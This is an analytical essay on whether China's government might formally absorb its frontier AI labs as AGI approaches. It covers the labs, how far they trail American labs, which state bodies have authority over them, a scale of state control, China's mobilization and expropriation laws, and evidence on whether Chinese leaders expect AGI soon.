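# Would Beijing formally absorb China's frontier AI labs as AGI nears?

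## China's leading AI labs and the state bodies above them

China's most capable AI models come mainly from private companies. Some, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, are young firms that do little besides train models and sell access to them. Others are the internet groups Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which have their own model teams. All of them answer to the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs), which registers their products and can block their foreign deals. Founders and private shareholders still control the companies, although state investors hold minority stakes in some.

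That arrangement could change as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, nears. Beijing could decide that such a consequential technology belongs in state hands and formally absorb the labs, by taking ownership of them or by putting their staff and computers under its direct command. It could also leave them private and keep directing them through rules, money and instruction.

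### Basic terms

American and Chinese writers mean somewhat different things by AGI. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, cites the commission's definition of AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition is stricter than most. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can be translated as "AGI" or "general AI", and Luong explains that Chinese documents use it to mean broadly capable AI, without claiming that the system equals human intelligence. The goals attached to it are often developmental, such as raising productivity in manufacturing. A Chinese plan that calls for progress in 通用人工智能 may therefore have little to do with what an American lab means by AGI.

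A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough hardware can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for others to download but usually keeps the training data private. If the model is closed, the developer keeps the weights private too and sells access through an app or a programming interface.

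Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Luong gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from the same year. By these figures, Grok 4 took about 33 times as much compute to train. Both figures are estimates from outside the companies, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, labels both "speculative".

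A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability in its own country, so a Chinese lab can qualify even if it trails American labs. A state-owned enterprise is a company that the state controls through its ownership stake, so a small stake held by a government fund does not make a firm state-owned.

### The labs

The table below describes the seven labs that matter most to the question, as of late 2026. They publish little about their hardware, so the last column gives only the broad source of their chips.

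| Lab | Who controls it | Legal form | Stock listing | Latest leading model | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng | Private company | None | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Nvidia, moving to Huawei |
| Moonshot AI | Founders led by Yang Zhilin | Private company | None | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nvidia |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Founders' group, no majority owner | Mainland joint-stock company | Hong Kong; mainland listing planned | GLM-5.3 | Nvidia, partly rented; some Huawei |
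| Alibaba (Qwen team) | No controlling shareholder; Alibaba's partners nominate most directors | Unit of a Cayman Islands company | New York and Hong Kong | Qwen 4 | Nvidia; own designs |
| ByteDance | Founder Zhang Yiming, with large outside investors | Cayman Islands company | None | Doubao series | Nvidia, partly rented abroad |
| Tencent | No controlling shareholder; the Dutch-listed investor Prosus has the largest stake | Cayman Islands company | Hong Kong | Hunyuan series | Nvidia |
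| MiniMax | Founder Yan Junjie, through weighted votes | Cayman Islands company | Hong Kong | M series (M2.5 in March 2026) | Nvidia |

The Cayman Islands entries reflect a common arrangement among Chinese internet companies. Foreign investors buy shares in an offshore parent, which controls the operating business in China through subsidiaries and contracts.

Z.ai has the closest ties to a state institution by origin. Its founders came from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a history of the firm's models, dates the company to 2019 and says a Tsinghua research group released the first GLM model in March 2021. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce put the company on its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to it. MiniMax, by contrast, is a commercial start-up that raised $619 million when it went public in Hong Kong,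 according to Luong.

China's leading AI labs are small next to their American rivals. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The internet companies among them have other resources, including many users. ByteDance's chatbot alone has about 380 million a month.

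Two of the start-ups have said openly that they are working towards AGI. *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (Semafor, June 2026) reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI, while Zhipu planned to fund its AGI work with the proceeds of a mainland listing.

Most of these companies publish the weights of their best models, but Alibaba kept Qwen 4 closed. Other serious developers beyond these seven include the phone maker Xiaomi, which trains competitive open-weight models, and several state-run institutes.

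### How far they trail the American frontier

Press accounts in late 2026 put the Chinese labs anywhere from two to nine months behind. Most of the figures come from two organisations, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, which measure different things.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge in its Intelligence Index. Anthropic's strongest public model scored 65 in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 19 points lower, at 46, in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* listing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* makes the same comparison but gives Kimi 47, a difference too small to matter.

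The gap had looked far smaller a month earlier, and part of the increase came from a change in the index. On 24 October, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that the new Kimi had overtaken even OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on the index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page listed its score as 55 under the old version. Three days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, which draws 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or held-out answers. Kimi fell to 46, Astra stood at 57, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November added the other 7 points. Scores from before and after 27 October are not directly comparable.

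Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks. The institute uses it to measure how long ago an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese one. Since 2023 this gap has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. For late 2026, Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI report that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The 80,000 Hours figure of "six and a half months" falls in the same range.

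ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, also starts from Epoch AI's work but argues that this work understates the American lead because it dates models by their public release. American labs often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The analysis therefore adds about two months to the lead, based on the writer's own estimate.

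The same analysis distinguishes the present gap from the gap that would exist if Chinese labs could not learn from American models. It relies on estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese labs close about half of that lead through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. The evidence for that share is thin, and several of the Chinese labs deny that their progress came from distillation.

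Lower figures usually compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months this way in the first part of 2026. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported the same figure from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who writes about language models, counts how many days each open-weight model came out after the first closed model to reach the same score. He uses a separate Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which stays fixed over time. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that most of his results are between two and six months, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the model it equalled.

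EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi had caught up "within 93 days", a widely repeated figure that needs correcting. In Raschka's data, 93 days is the time from the release of Fable 5.1 to 3 December, the date of his latest ranking. Kimi had matched Fable 5.1 a month earlier, and by December Anthropic had a better model.

The highest figure, nine months, is a projection in the Tom's Hardware article, which names no source for it. The projection depends on American firms stopping distillation. Washington has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese customers.

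Some newspapers express the gap as a percentage of test scores instead. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) used a June figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. These percentages can't be converted into months, and both predate the new index and Claude Fable 5.2. The best-supported estimate for the public models of November 2026 is six to seven months. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because American labs hold some of their work back.

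### Who decides what in Beijing

In China the Party sets the direction and the government carries it out, often through several ministries whose powers overlap. Nine bodies matter for the labs.

- The Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's seven top leaders under Xi Jinping, settles national strategy. A decision to take over the labs would almost certainly need its assent.
- The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body that dates from 2023, sets priorities for research and technology across the whole government.
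- The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the national plans that ministries and provinces carry out, including the AI development plan of 2017 and the "AI+" initiative of August 2025, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, coordinates economic policy, approves large investment projects and houses the office that screens foreign investment for security risks.
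- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing and telecoms, and with them much of the policy on chips, data centres and industrial standards for AI.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) manages state research programmes and does the daily work of the Central Science and Technology Commission.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) controls exports and keeps the catalogue of technologies that companies may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence.
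- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, polices online content and data and registers generative AI services that companies offer to the public.
- The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) acts as shareholder for the large enterprises that belong to the central government, such as China Mobile. None of the seven labs is among them.

The balance between these bodies has shifted with the leadership's worries. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traces the changes since 2017 in a history of Chinese AI policy. MOST led at first, when the leadership wanted to build up an industry and regulated it little. The CAC became dominant from 2020, during a campaign against the big technology companies. Its rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media required firms to register their algorithms with it.

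OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 persuaded Chinese leaders that their companies had fallen behind, just as the economy was weakening. In April 2023 the CAC, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data. Scholars objected in public, companies including Baidu lobbied more quietly, and the final version that July was considerably milder. The NDRC, the state planning agency, signed it directly after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. Signature order indicates rank in the Chinese bureaucracy, and the Carnegie Endowment reads this one as a sign that the NDRC had begun to challenge the CAC's control of AI policy.

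## What would count as formal absorption

None of these agencies owns any of the seven labs, but several can already bar a lab from certain activities. Whether Beijing will absorb the labs therefore depends on which kinds of control count as absorption.

### Four kinds of control

The word "nationalization" runs together four questions about a company.

- Who owns it? The owners receive the profits and can sell the business.
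- Who appoints its managers? Whoever can dismiss the chief executive has a strong hold on the firm, even without giving daily orders.
- Who commands its staff and compute? This person or body decides what the researchers work on and which training runs get the chips.
- Who decides on releases? This covers whether a model comes out at all, who may use it and whether the developer publishes the weights.

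The same people often hold all four powers, but not always. Alibaba's partners nominate most of its directors without holding a controlling stake. A state fund can own part of a lab without giving its researchers orders. A government can also decide on a release without owning any of the lab. In 2026 Washington temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model from the private American company Anthropic. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the episode as a test of who has authority over releases.

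That article, from a journal of the American University in Cairo, argues for watching who holds a model, who may use it, who authorises its release and who makes the final decisions, rather than who owns it. These powers are closer to what a government wants from a lab. But outsiders can often check ownership, because company registers and stock exchange filings list shareholders, whereas nobody publishes the instructions that officials give by telephone.

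### The five levels

The table arranges the state's powers over a lab from weakest to strongest.

| Level | What the state does | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets general rules and registers products | The CAC, the internet regulator, registers generative AI services for the public |
| 2 | Gives informal instructions or holds minority stakes | The national AI fund, a state fund of 60 billion yuan, has a stake in DeepSeek |
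| 3 | Approves releases or gets priority access to models | Washington's temporary restriction on Fable 5 |
| 4 | Assigns work to labs and pools computing | Beijing's plans for national dispatch of computing power, a partial example |
| 5 | Owns a lab or commands it directly | China's state-run institutes that train their own models |

A lab can be subject to several levels at once, and its place on the scale is the highest of these. The boundaries between levels are not always sharp. For example, registration counts as level 3 if officials use it to hold back a particular model.

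China has only parts of level 4 in place. The Cairo Review describes how SASAC, the shareholder of the central state enterprises, is pushing those companies to invest more in computing. It also cites language in the current five-year plan on monitoring and dispatching computing power nationally. A lab that rents such capacity is still a customer. It would reach level 4 if a ministry assigned it part of a shared model and time on a common cluster to do the work.

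Formal absorption is level 5. It requires a documentable act, meaning one that an outsider could cite, such as a law, an order or a share transfer. The act must give the state either ownership of a lab or direct command of its staff, computing and releases. Ownership here means a controlling stake, normally more than half of the votes. Command must cover all three because a state that controls only the computers still depends on someone else to build the model.

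The last condition excludes rumours, but if Beijing took command of a lab through a secret order, the public record would show no absorption until evidence emerged.

### Buying a lab or merging it into a state enterprise

The least disruptive route is a purchase. A state fund or enterprise would need a willing seller and enough money for a controlling stake. At DeepSeek, it would have to persuade only the founder, Liang Wenfeng. Z.ai has no majority owner, so a buyer would have to deal with many shareholders. Hong Kong's takeover code would also normally require a buyer that reached 30% of Z.ai's votes to offer to buy the remaining shares.

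ByteDance, Alibaba and the other groups with Cayman Islands parents are harder to buy. The state could acquire the parent, which has foreign shareholders, or only the operating business in China. Buying only the Chinese business would leave those shareholders with stakes in a company that had lost its main asset, and they would probably fight the purchase.

In a merger, a state-owned enterprise would absorb the lab, or the two would combine into a new company. China's Company Law requires two-thirds of the votes for a merger, so a founder with more than a third can block one. The enterprise's state shareholder would also have to agree.

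A founder's legal right to refuse to sell may give him little protection if his company depends on officials for chips, permits and customers. A sale under such pressure would still count as formal absorption, since the test is whether control changed hands.

### Taking a lab under the mobilization law

The National Defense Mobilization Law allows the state to act without the owner's consent. China's legislature revised it in August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 October. 党建网, a website of the Party's propaganda department, published the official text in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). The law defines mobilization as turning "economic and social strength into defence strength".

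Article 13 allows mobilization only if there is a threat to China's "sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security and development interests". The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, then decides on full or partial mobilization, and the president issues the order. Under Article 14, if a direct threat demands an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can take the necessary measures at once and report to the Standing Committee at the same time.

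Article 63 applies once the state has decided to mobilize. It lets governments at county level and above take civilian resources when stockpiles cannot meet the need in time, according to *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). They can requisition property (征用), which means using and returning it, or expropriate it (征收), which people generally understand as taking it permanently. The 2010 version of the law provided only for requisition.

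The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, argued in its *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) that the revision implies more permanent control over private assets. It added that Beijing could use the law short of war and could use it to mobilize the civilian AI sector. That reading is possible because the phrase "development interests" is broad and new to this law. But the think tank also writes that expropriation has replaced requisition, when the law's tenth chapter includes both.

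The state already had this power before 2026. Article 51 of the National Defense Law (China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense*, 2020) let it "expropriate or requisition" equipment, vehicles, buildings and other property from organisations and individuals for mobilization, and provided for "fair and reasonable" compensation for their direct economic losses. The 2026 revision therefore looks more like an alignment of two laws than a new claim on private companies. This fits an observation in Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* that Beijing often uses national laws to codify what officials already do.

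The April 2026 draft, available as NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), defined the civilian resources the state could take this way as "facilities, equipment, premises and other materials" for production, services and daily life. Data centres and chips clearly fit this definition. Company shares do not obviously fit, and neither do model weights, which are files, but if the state took the servers, it would also hold any weights stored on them.

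A separate chapter of the draft allowed governments to call up men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for defence service, and it lifted the age limits for specialists with particular skills. Those who supported military operations would take orders from the military while their employers kept paying their wages, so a lab could lose command of researchers it still employed.

Mobilization would therefore give the state command of a lab more readily than ownership of it. That command would in principle be temporary, because Article 19 requires the authorities to lift the measures once the threat has passed.

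The law has a smaller effect in peacetime. Xu Kui, a professor at China's National Defence University, explains in an interview (佟 2026, *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*) that the revision obliges organisations to supply data for surveys of mobilization potential. Officials could presumably use such a survey to ask a lab how many chips and engineers it has. That would be level 1 control, but it would make a later takeover easier to plan.

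### Expropriation under the constitution

Article 13 of China's constitution allows the state to expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest, in accordance with law and with compensation. The state can do this without facing a military threat, but it needs a statute. The Legislation Law reserves the expropriation of non-state property for laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee.

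The Civil Code's general provision on expropriation covers land, buildings and other immovable property, so seizing a lab's shares in peacetime would probably require a new law or a very broad reading of an existing one. The leadership could easily get such a law, since the legislature does not defy the Party. But a new law would be public and would leave little doubt that formal absorption had taken place.

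### What the Private Economy Promotion Law protects

The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, promises to protect private businesses' property and their right to manage their own affairs. The Cairo Review describes it as restating the official policy of supporting both the public and private sectors.

The law does not prohibit takeovers, but it requires officials who expropriate or requisition property to follow legal conditions and procedures and pay fair compensation. It places even fewer limits on a purchase or merger that the shareholders agree to.

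Beijing gave similar assurances about the mobilization law. 聯合新聞網's *陸修訂國防動員法「徵收條款」適用台商？* reported that in September 2026 a spokeswoman for its Taiwan Affairs Office said expropriation and requisition had clear legal conditions and procedures, and that Taiwanese investors need not worry. Such procedures offer limited protection because the courts, as Domino Theory notes, are not meaningfully independent of the Party.

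The promotion law places work on the private economy under the Party's leadership. A company might use the law against a county government that demands money or seizes equipment, but hardly against the Politburo Standing Committee, which can have the law amended and faces no court that would overrule it. The restraint on the top leadership is political, because Beijing passed the law to reassure entrepreneurs and seizing a famous start-up would undo much of its effect.

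### Four borderline cases

Suppose a state fund buys 1% of a lab and receives a board seat and a veto over certain decisions, an arrangement called a "golden share". The founder still owns the company, chooses its managers and directs its research. This is level 2, or level 3 if the veto covers model releases. It falls short of absorption because a veto lets the state stop a project but not order a different one.

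A private lab that trains only on state computers and needs a licence for each release is much closer to the line. Officials could halt its work by withdrawing the computers, and they could keep any of its models off the market. But the lab remains at level 4 as long as the founder hires the researchers and decides what they try, because the state doesn't command the staff. It would cross the line if the terms for using the computers let officials set the research programme and reassign people. Some readers will find this too strict, because if the main question is whether Beijing could stop a dangerous model, the lab is already under state control.

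The third case is a company that survives while its researchers go on secondment to a national laboratory. If a few dozen people leave for a joint project and the rest carry on, this is level 4. If a government order moves the core model team, and the national laboratory also takes over the computing and decides on releases, the company's lab has passed to the state. The company may continue to run a chatbot and pay salaries, but it no longer controls the work that made it a frontier lab.

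A state-led merger is formal absorption if the share register shows that a state enterprise holds most of the votes in the merged company, because the new owner can then replace the founder whenever it likes. This is true even if the founder stays in charge and customers and staff notice no change. If officials only arrange a merger between two private labs, the result is consolidation under private ownership.

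### "Soft nationalization" in the United States

The broader term "soft nationalization", which comes from American debates, describes a government gaining increasing influence over labs through rules, contracts and security requirements while the labs remain privately owned. Total nationalization would transfer both ownership and control to the state.

The Cairo Review predicts that the American process would have three stages. The government would first demand information, such as test results and reports on large computing clusters. It would then require its permission for some training runs and releases. Finally, it would bring the labs into classified work, with secure facilities and priority access to hardware. These stages roughly match levels 1, 3 and 4. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if these measures failed to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

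The article prefers the term "state steering" for China and predicts a similar order of events there. Even in an emergency, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing, mandatory government access and control over the allocation of computing. It would turn to expropriation if those measures failed or a particular company became "both central and unmanageable". The argument is plausible, but it is a judgement about how leaders would behave, since there are no past takeovers of AI labs to study.

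The American term "soft nationalization" helps explain how a state can gain power over a lab without buying it. But it works badly as a yes-or-no test, because many industries have to report safety results to a government and few people would call them nationalized. If reporting and registration were enough, China would have softly nationalized its labs as soon as the CAC began to register their products.

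### One set of facts, three answers

Suppose forecasters must answer the question "Will China nationalize DeepSeek before 2030?" In March 2028 the State Council publishes an order creating a national AGI programme. Liang Wenfeng keeps most of DeepSeek's shares, and a state fund holds 10%. Under the order, the programme's directors assign DeepSeek's researchers their tasks, allocate its computing power and decide on its releases.

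The table shows what would count as formal absorption under three definitions. Its last column changes one fact, so that the order covers computing and releases but Liang continues to direct the staff.

| Definition | Test | Full order | Order without command of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | The state has a controlling stake | No | No |
| Formal absorption | The state has a controlling stake, or a documentable act gives it command of staff, computing and releases | Yes | No |
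| Soft nationalization | The state has a decisive say over computing or releases | Yes | Yes |

Two forecasters could expect this future and still give different probabilities, because one counts owning shares as absorption and the other counts controlling releases. The number of labs also matters. If the state bought Z.ai and left the other six alone, a question about "a Chinese frontier lab" would resolve yes, but one about "China's frontier labs" might well resolve no.

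## Whether China's leaders expect AGI soon

Any forecast that Beijing will absorb the labs as AGI nears assumes that China's leaders would notice AGI was close and would think it decisive, meaning that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage. Leaders have little reason to seize a company for AGI now if they think it is decades away, or if they expect it soon but see it mainly as better factory software.

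China's top leaders say little in public about either point, so most of the evidence comes from plans, budgets and official accounts of meetings.

### The case that AGI is already a central goal

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an October 2025 brief from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that the Party has worked towards AGI since 2017. The State Council's AI plan that year listed general AI models and theory among its research topics. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's leadership body of about two dozen members, that scientists should venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI. He did not use the term AGI, as the brief acknowledges.

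The term AGI entered local policy first. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In May 2023 the city published measures to pool computing power from several clouds, pay for research on large models and explore "new paths" to AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and a competition there attracted more than 300 project teams. In April 2025 Shanghai divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

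The national leadership took up the term "AGI" in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Politburo called for developing 通用人工智能, which can also mean general-purpose AI, and for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. Two years later, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model impressed people around the world, Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

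Jamestown puts particular weight on the AI+ plan of August 2025, formally the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). The Chinese text sets three milestones:

- By 2027, more than 70% of the potential market should use new smart devices, AI agents and similar products, and AI should be part of six broad areas, from science to public administration.
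- By 2030, the figure should exceed 90%, and AI should be an important source of economic growth.
- By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

The brief takes these milestones as confirmation that leaders now treat AGI as a goal. But the two percentages measure how widely people use AI, and China could reach both without any system that matched human intelligence. The local programmes are better evidence because they name AGI and fund research on it. Officials evidently think this research is worth funding, but they could expect results in 2028 or in 2050, since Beijing also funds research that may take decades, such as nuclear fusion.

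Jamestown's broader claim, that Beijing pursues advanced models and everyday applications together, is more convincing. If so, a policy document focused on factories and phones does not prove that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. But the claim is hard to test, since almost any spending on AI would fit it.

### The case that leaders mainly want useful products

In April 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an imaginary debate between a believer, who argued that China was racing to AGI, and a sceptic. ChinaTalk concluded that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, and found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon.

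Part of the dispute was over what the Politburo meant in a 2023 statement by a term translated into English as "AGI". The believer argued that the leaders must have discussed human-level AI, because everyone was talking about it at the time. The sceptic cited an article in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that explained the statement a couple of months later. The article contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI, described the general kind as able to do multiple tasks, and said it was still in its "early stages". Party media often clarify major announcements in this way, so the article is probably a better guide to the official meaning than the English translation.

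Stronger evidence that China's leaders expect AGI soon comes from Gao Wen, who heads a state laboratory in Shenzhen and once briefed Xi on AI. In February 2025 he wrote in the same newspaper that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". His article shows that at least one scientist with access to top leaders takes the idea seriously, but not that Xi agrees.

Government spending also supported the sceptic's view. An AI "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan spent only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. When the industry ministry later offered funding under the heading of AGI, it described projects aiming for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry put AGI in the same programme as the metaverse and humanoid robots.

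Larger sums have followed. The national AI fund has 60 billion yuan, but in early 2025 Alibaba alone said it would invest more than six times as much, 380 billion yuan, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years, but that money is for the whole AI industry, including robotics and new materials.

The believer argued that low spending could reflect a shortage of chips rather than doubt that AGI is close. The sceptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small, often underused clusters. A government convinced that AGI was close would presumably have tried harder to bring them together. This is reasonable evidence about 2024, though the debate included a warning that its arguments could date quickly.

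### What the plans of 2026 say

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing published in March 2026, is a more recent test. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that it is the first such plan since the current kind of AI became popular and since Washington restricted exports of advanced chips. If those events had convinced the leadership that AGI would decide the contest with the United States, the plan would have been an obvious place to act on that belief.

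The plan mentions AGI in chapter 12, at the end of a sentence about multimodal models, agents and embodied intelligence. It says China will "explore" paths for developing AGI (探索通用人工智能发展路径). The same chapter calls for examining whether very large computing clusters are justified (论证), but does not order their construction.

The plan is more forceful about other technologies. Chapter 8 promises "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) for breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, advanced instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The list is open-ended but does not name AI models. AI appears in the next section, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy. A leadership set on AGI might also put chips first, since they are arguably what China's labs need most. But the plan gives other reasons for the effort, such as weak points in supply chains,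 and the AI lead that chapter 13 calls for is in industrial applications.

Premier Li Qiang had given the same emphasis in February, when he led a State Council study session on AI+. He called for large-scale commercial use, but also for better models and early work on new technical approaches.

On 9 October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued joint opinions on developing "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth that comes from advanced technology. The document does not mention AGI. Item 10 restates the AI+ programme, with smart cars, AI phones and humanoid robots among its examples, and calls for breakthroughs in AI theory and core technologies. Item 2 invokes the new-type whole-nation system, the official method of concentrating resources on a chosen technology, but applies it to important manufacturing supply chains.

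The opinions end with a warning against bubbles and blind investment, and they threaten to punish officials whose rash projects cause heavy losses. Such caution would be odd in a government that expected AGI within a few years and thought it decisive, since building too few data centres would then be far worse than building too many. The omission of AGI is weaker evidence because the document is so broad. According to the National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces*, it turns Xi's statements on new quality productive forces since 2023 into 19 tasks that cover the whole economy, from farming to finance.

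Both documents also give private companies a larger role in state research by supporting capable firms in leading major national technology projects. The five-year plan adds that a company in charge of such a project should have more say over its technical route, partners and budget. These policies could move a lab to level 4, where the state assigns work, but they are evidence against a move to level 5, where the state owns or commands the lab.

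A State Council document on jobs issued later that month suggests that leaders expect AI's near-term disruption to be manageable with retraining and notice periods. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國務院：加快開發AI領域新職業，減緩AI應用就業替代影響* (2026) reported that the document encourages companies to warn workers before AI replaces them and calls for caution in labour-intensive industries.

### What founders say

Much of the boldest Chinese talk about AGI comes from company bosses. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a certainty and artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. But Robin Li, who runs Baidu, has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI.

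Jamestown cites Wu's remark as a sign that the party-state now sees AGI as attainable. The inference is weak because a chief executive has his own reasons to talk this way. Wu's published argument for AGI was commercial. He argued that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the largest industry on earth.

Founders do have access to leaders. Liang met both Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025, after R1's success, but the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD. The government's work report that spring promoted AI+, the wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate argued that if Liang had hoped to persuade Li Qiang to push for AGI, he seemed to have failed. What Liang said in those meetings is not public.

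### Claude Mythos and the American warnings

The American models of 2026 gave Beijing a stronger reason to worry. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported private fear in China of Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model that has powerful hacking abilities and that China could not obtain. Private fear is hard to verify, but Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, soon published an official article that named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure and listed six dangers of AI (Stan, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, 2026).

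Chen was concerned about what the models could do to Chinese networks, and a minister can fear that without believing AGI is near. His article is therefore weak evidence of whether leaders expect AGI soon. But it suggests that they might tighten control over Chinese labs because of one dangerous ability, long before anyone agreed that a model counted as AGI.

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development while asking Washington to keep its chip restrictions on China. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering" in response. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily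 described it as a response to Chinese competition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

The replies in these two reports are about containment and competition, not the claim, common among American labs by then, that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Beijing might have dismissed that claim as marketing, or taken it seriously but seen no benefit in saying so, particularly with a summit between Xi and Donald Trump less than two weeks away.

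The October opinions came out after all this and kept the old priorities. Documents of that rank take months to draft, so they may not reflect what leaders had concluded by September, and a secret change of mind would not show in them. Still, the public record at the end of 2026 fits the view of ChinaTalk's sceptic better than Jamestown's reading. The leadership wants China to excel in AI but shows no sign of organising the economy around the early arrival of AGI.

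### Whether Beijing would notice in time

Leaders who do not expect AGI now could still change their minds if it seemed close, and they do receive expert advice. Researchers told Premier Li Qiang in 2024 that China lagged behind the US in AI and relied too much on American technology (Mendoza 2024, *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned*). The director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory lectured at Li's study session in February 2026.

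China's leaders have not reliably anticipated AI breakthroughs. ChatGPT caught them off guard in 2022. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy, reports that even the success of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, seems to have surprised them. In both cases, Beijing changed policy after a public release. Since American labs hold some models back, Beijing could learn of a decisive advance late unless its intelligence services found out first.

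### What this means for the timing of a takeover

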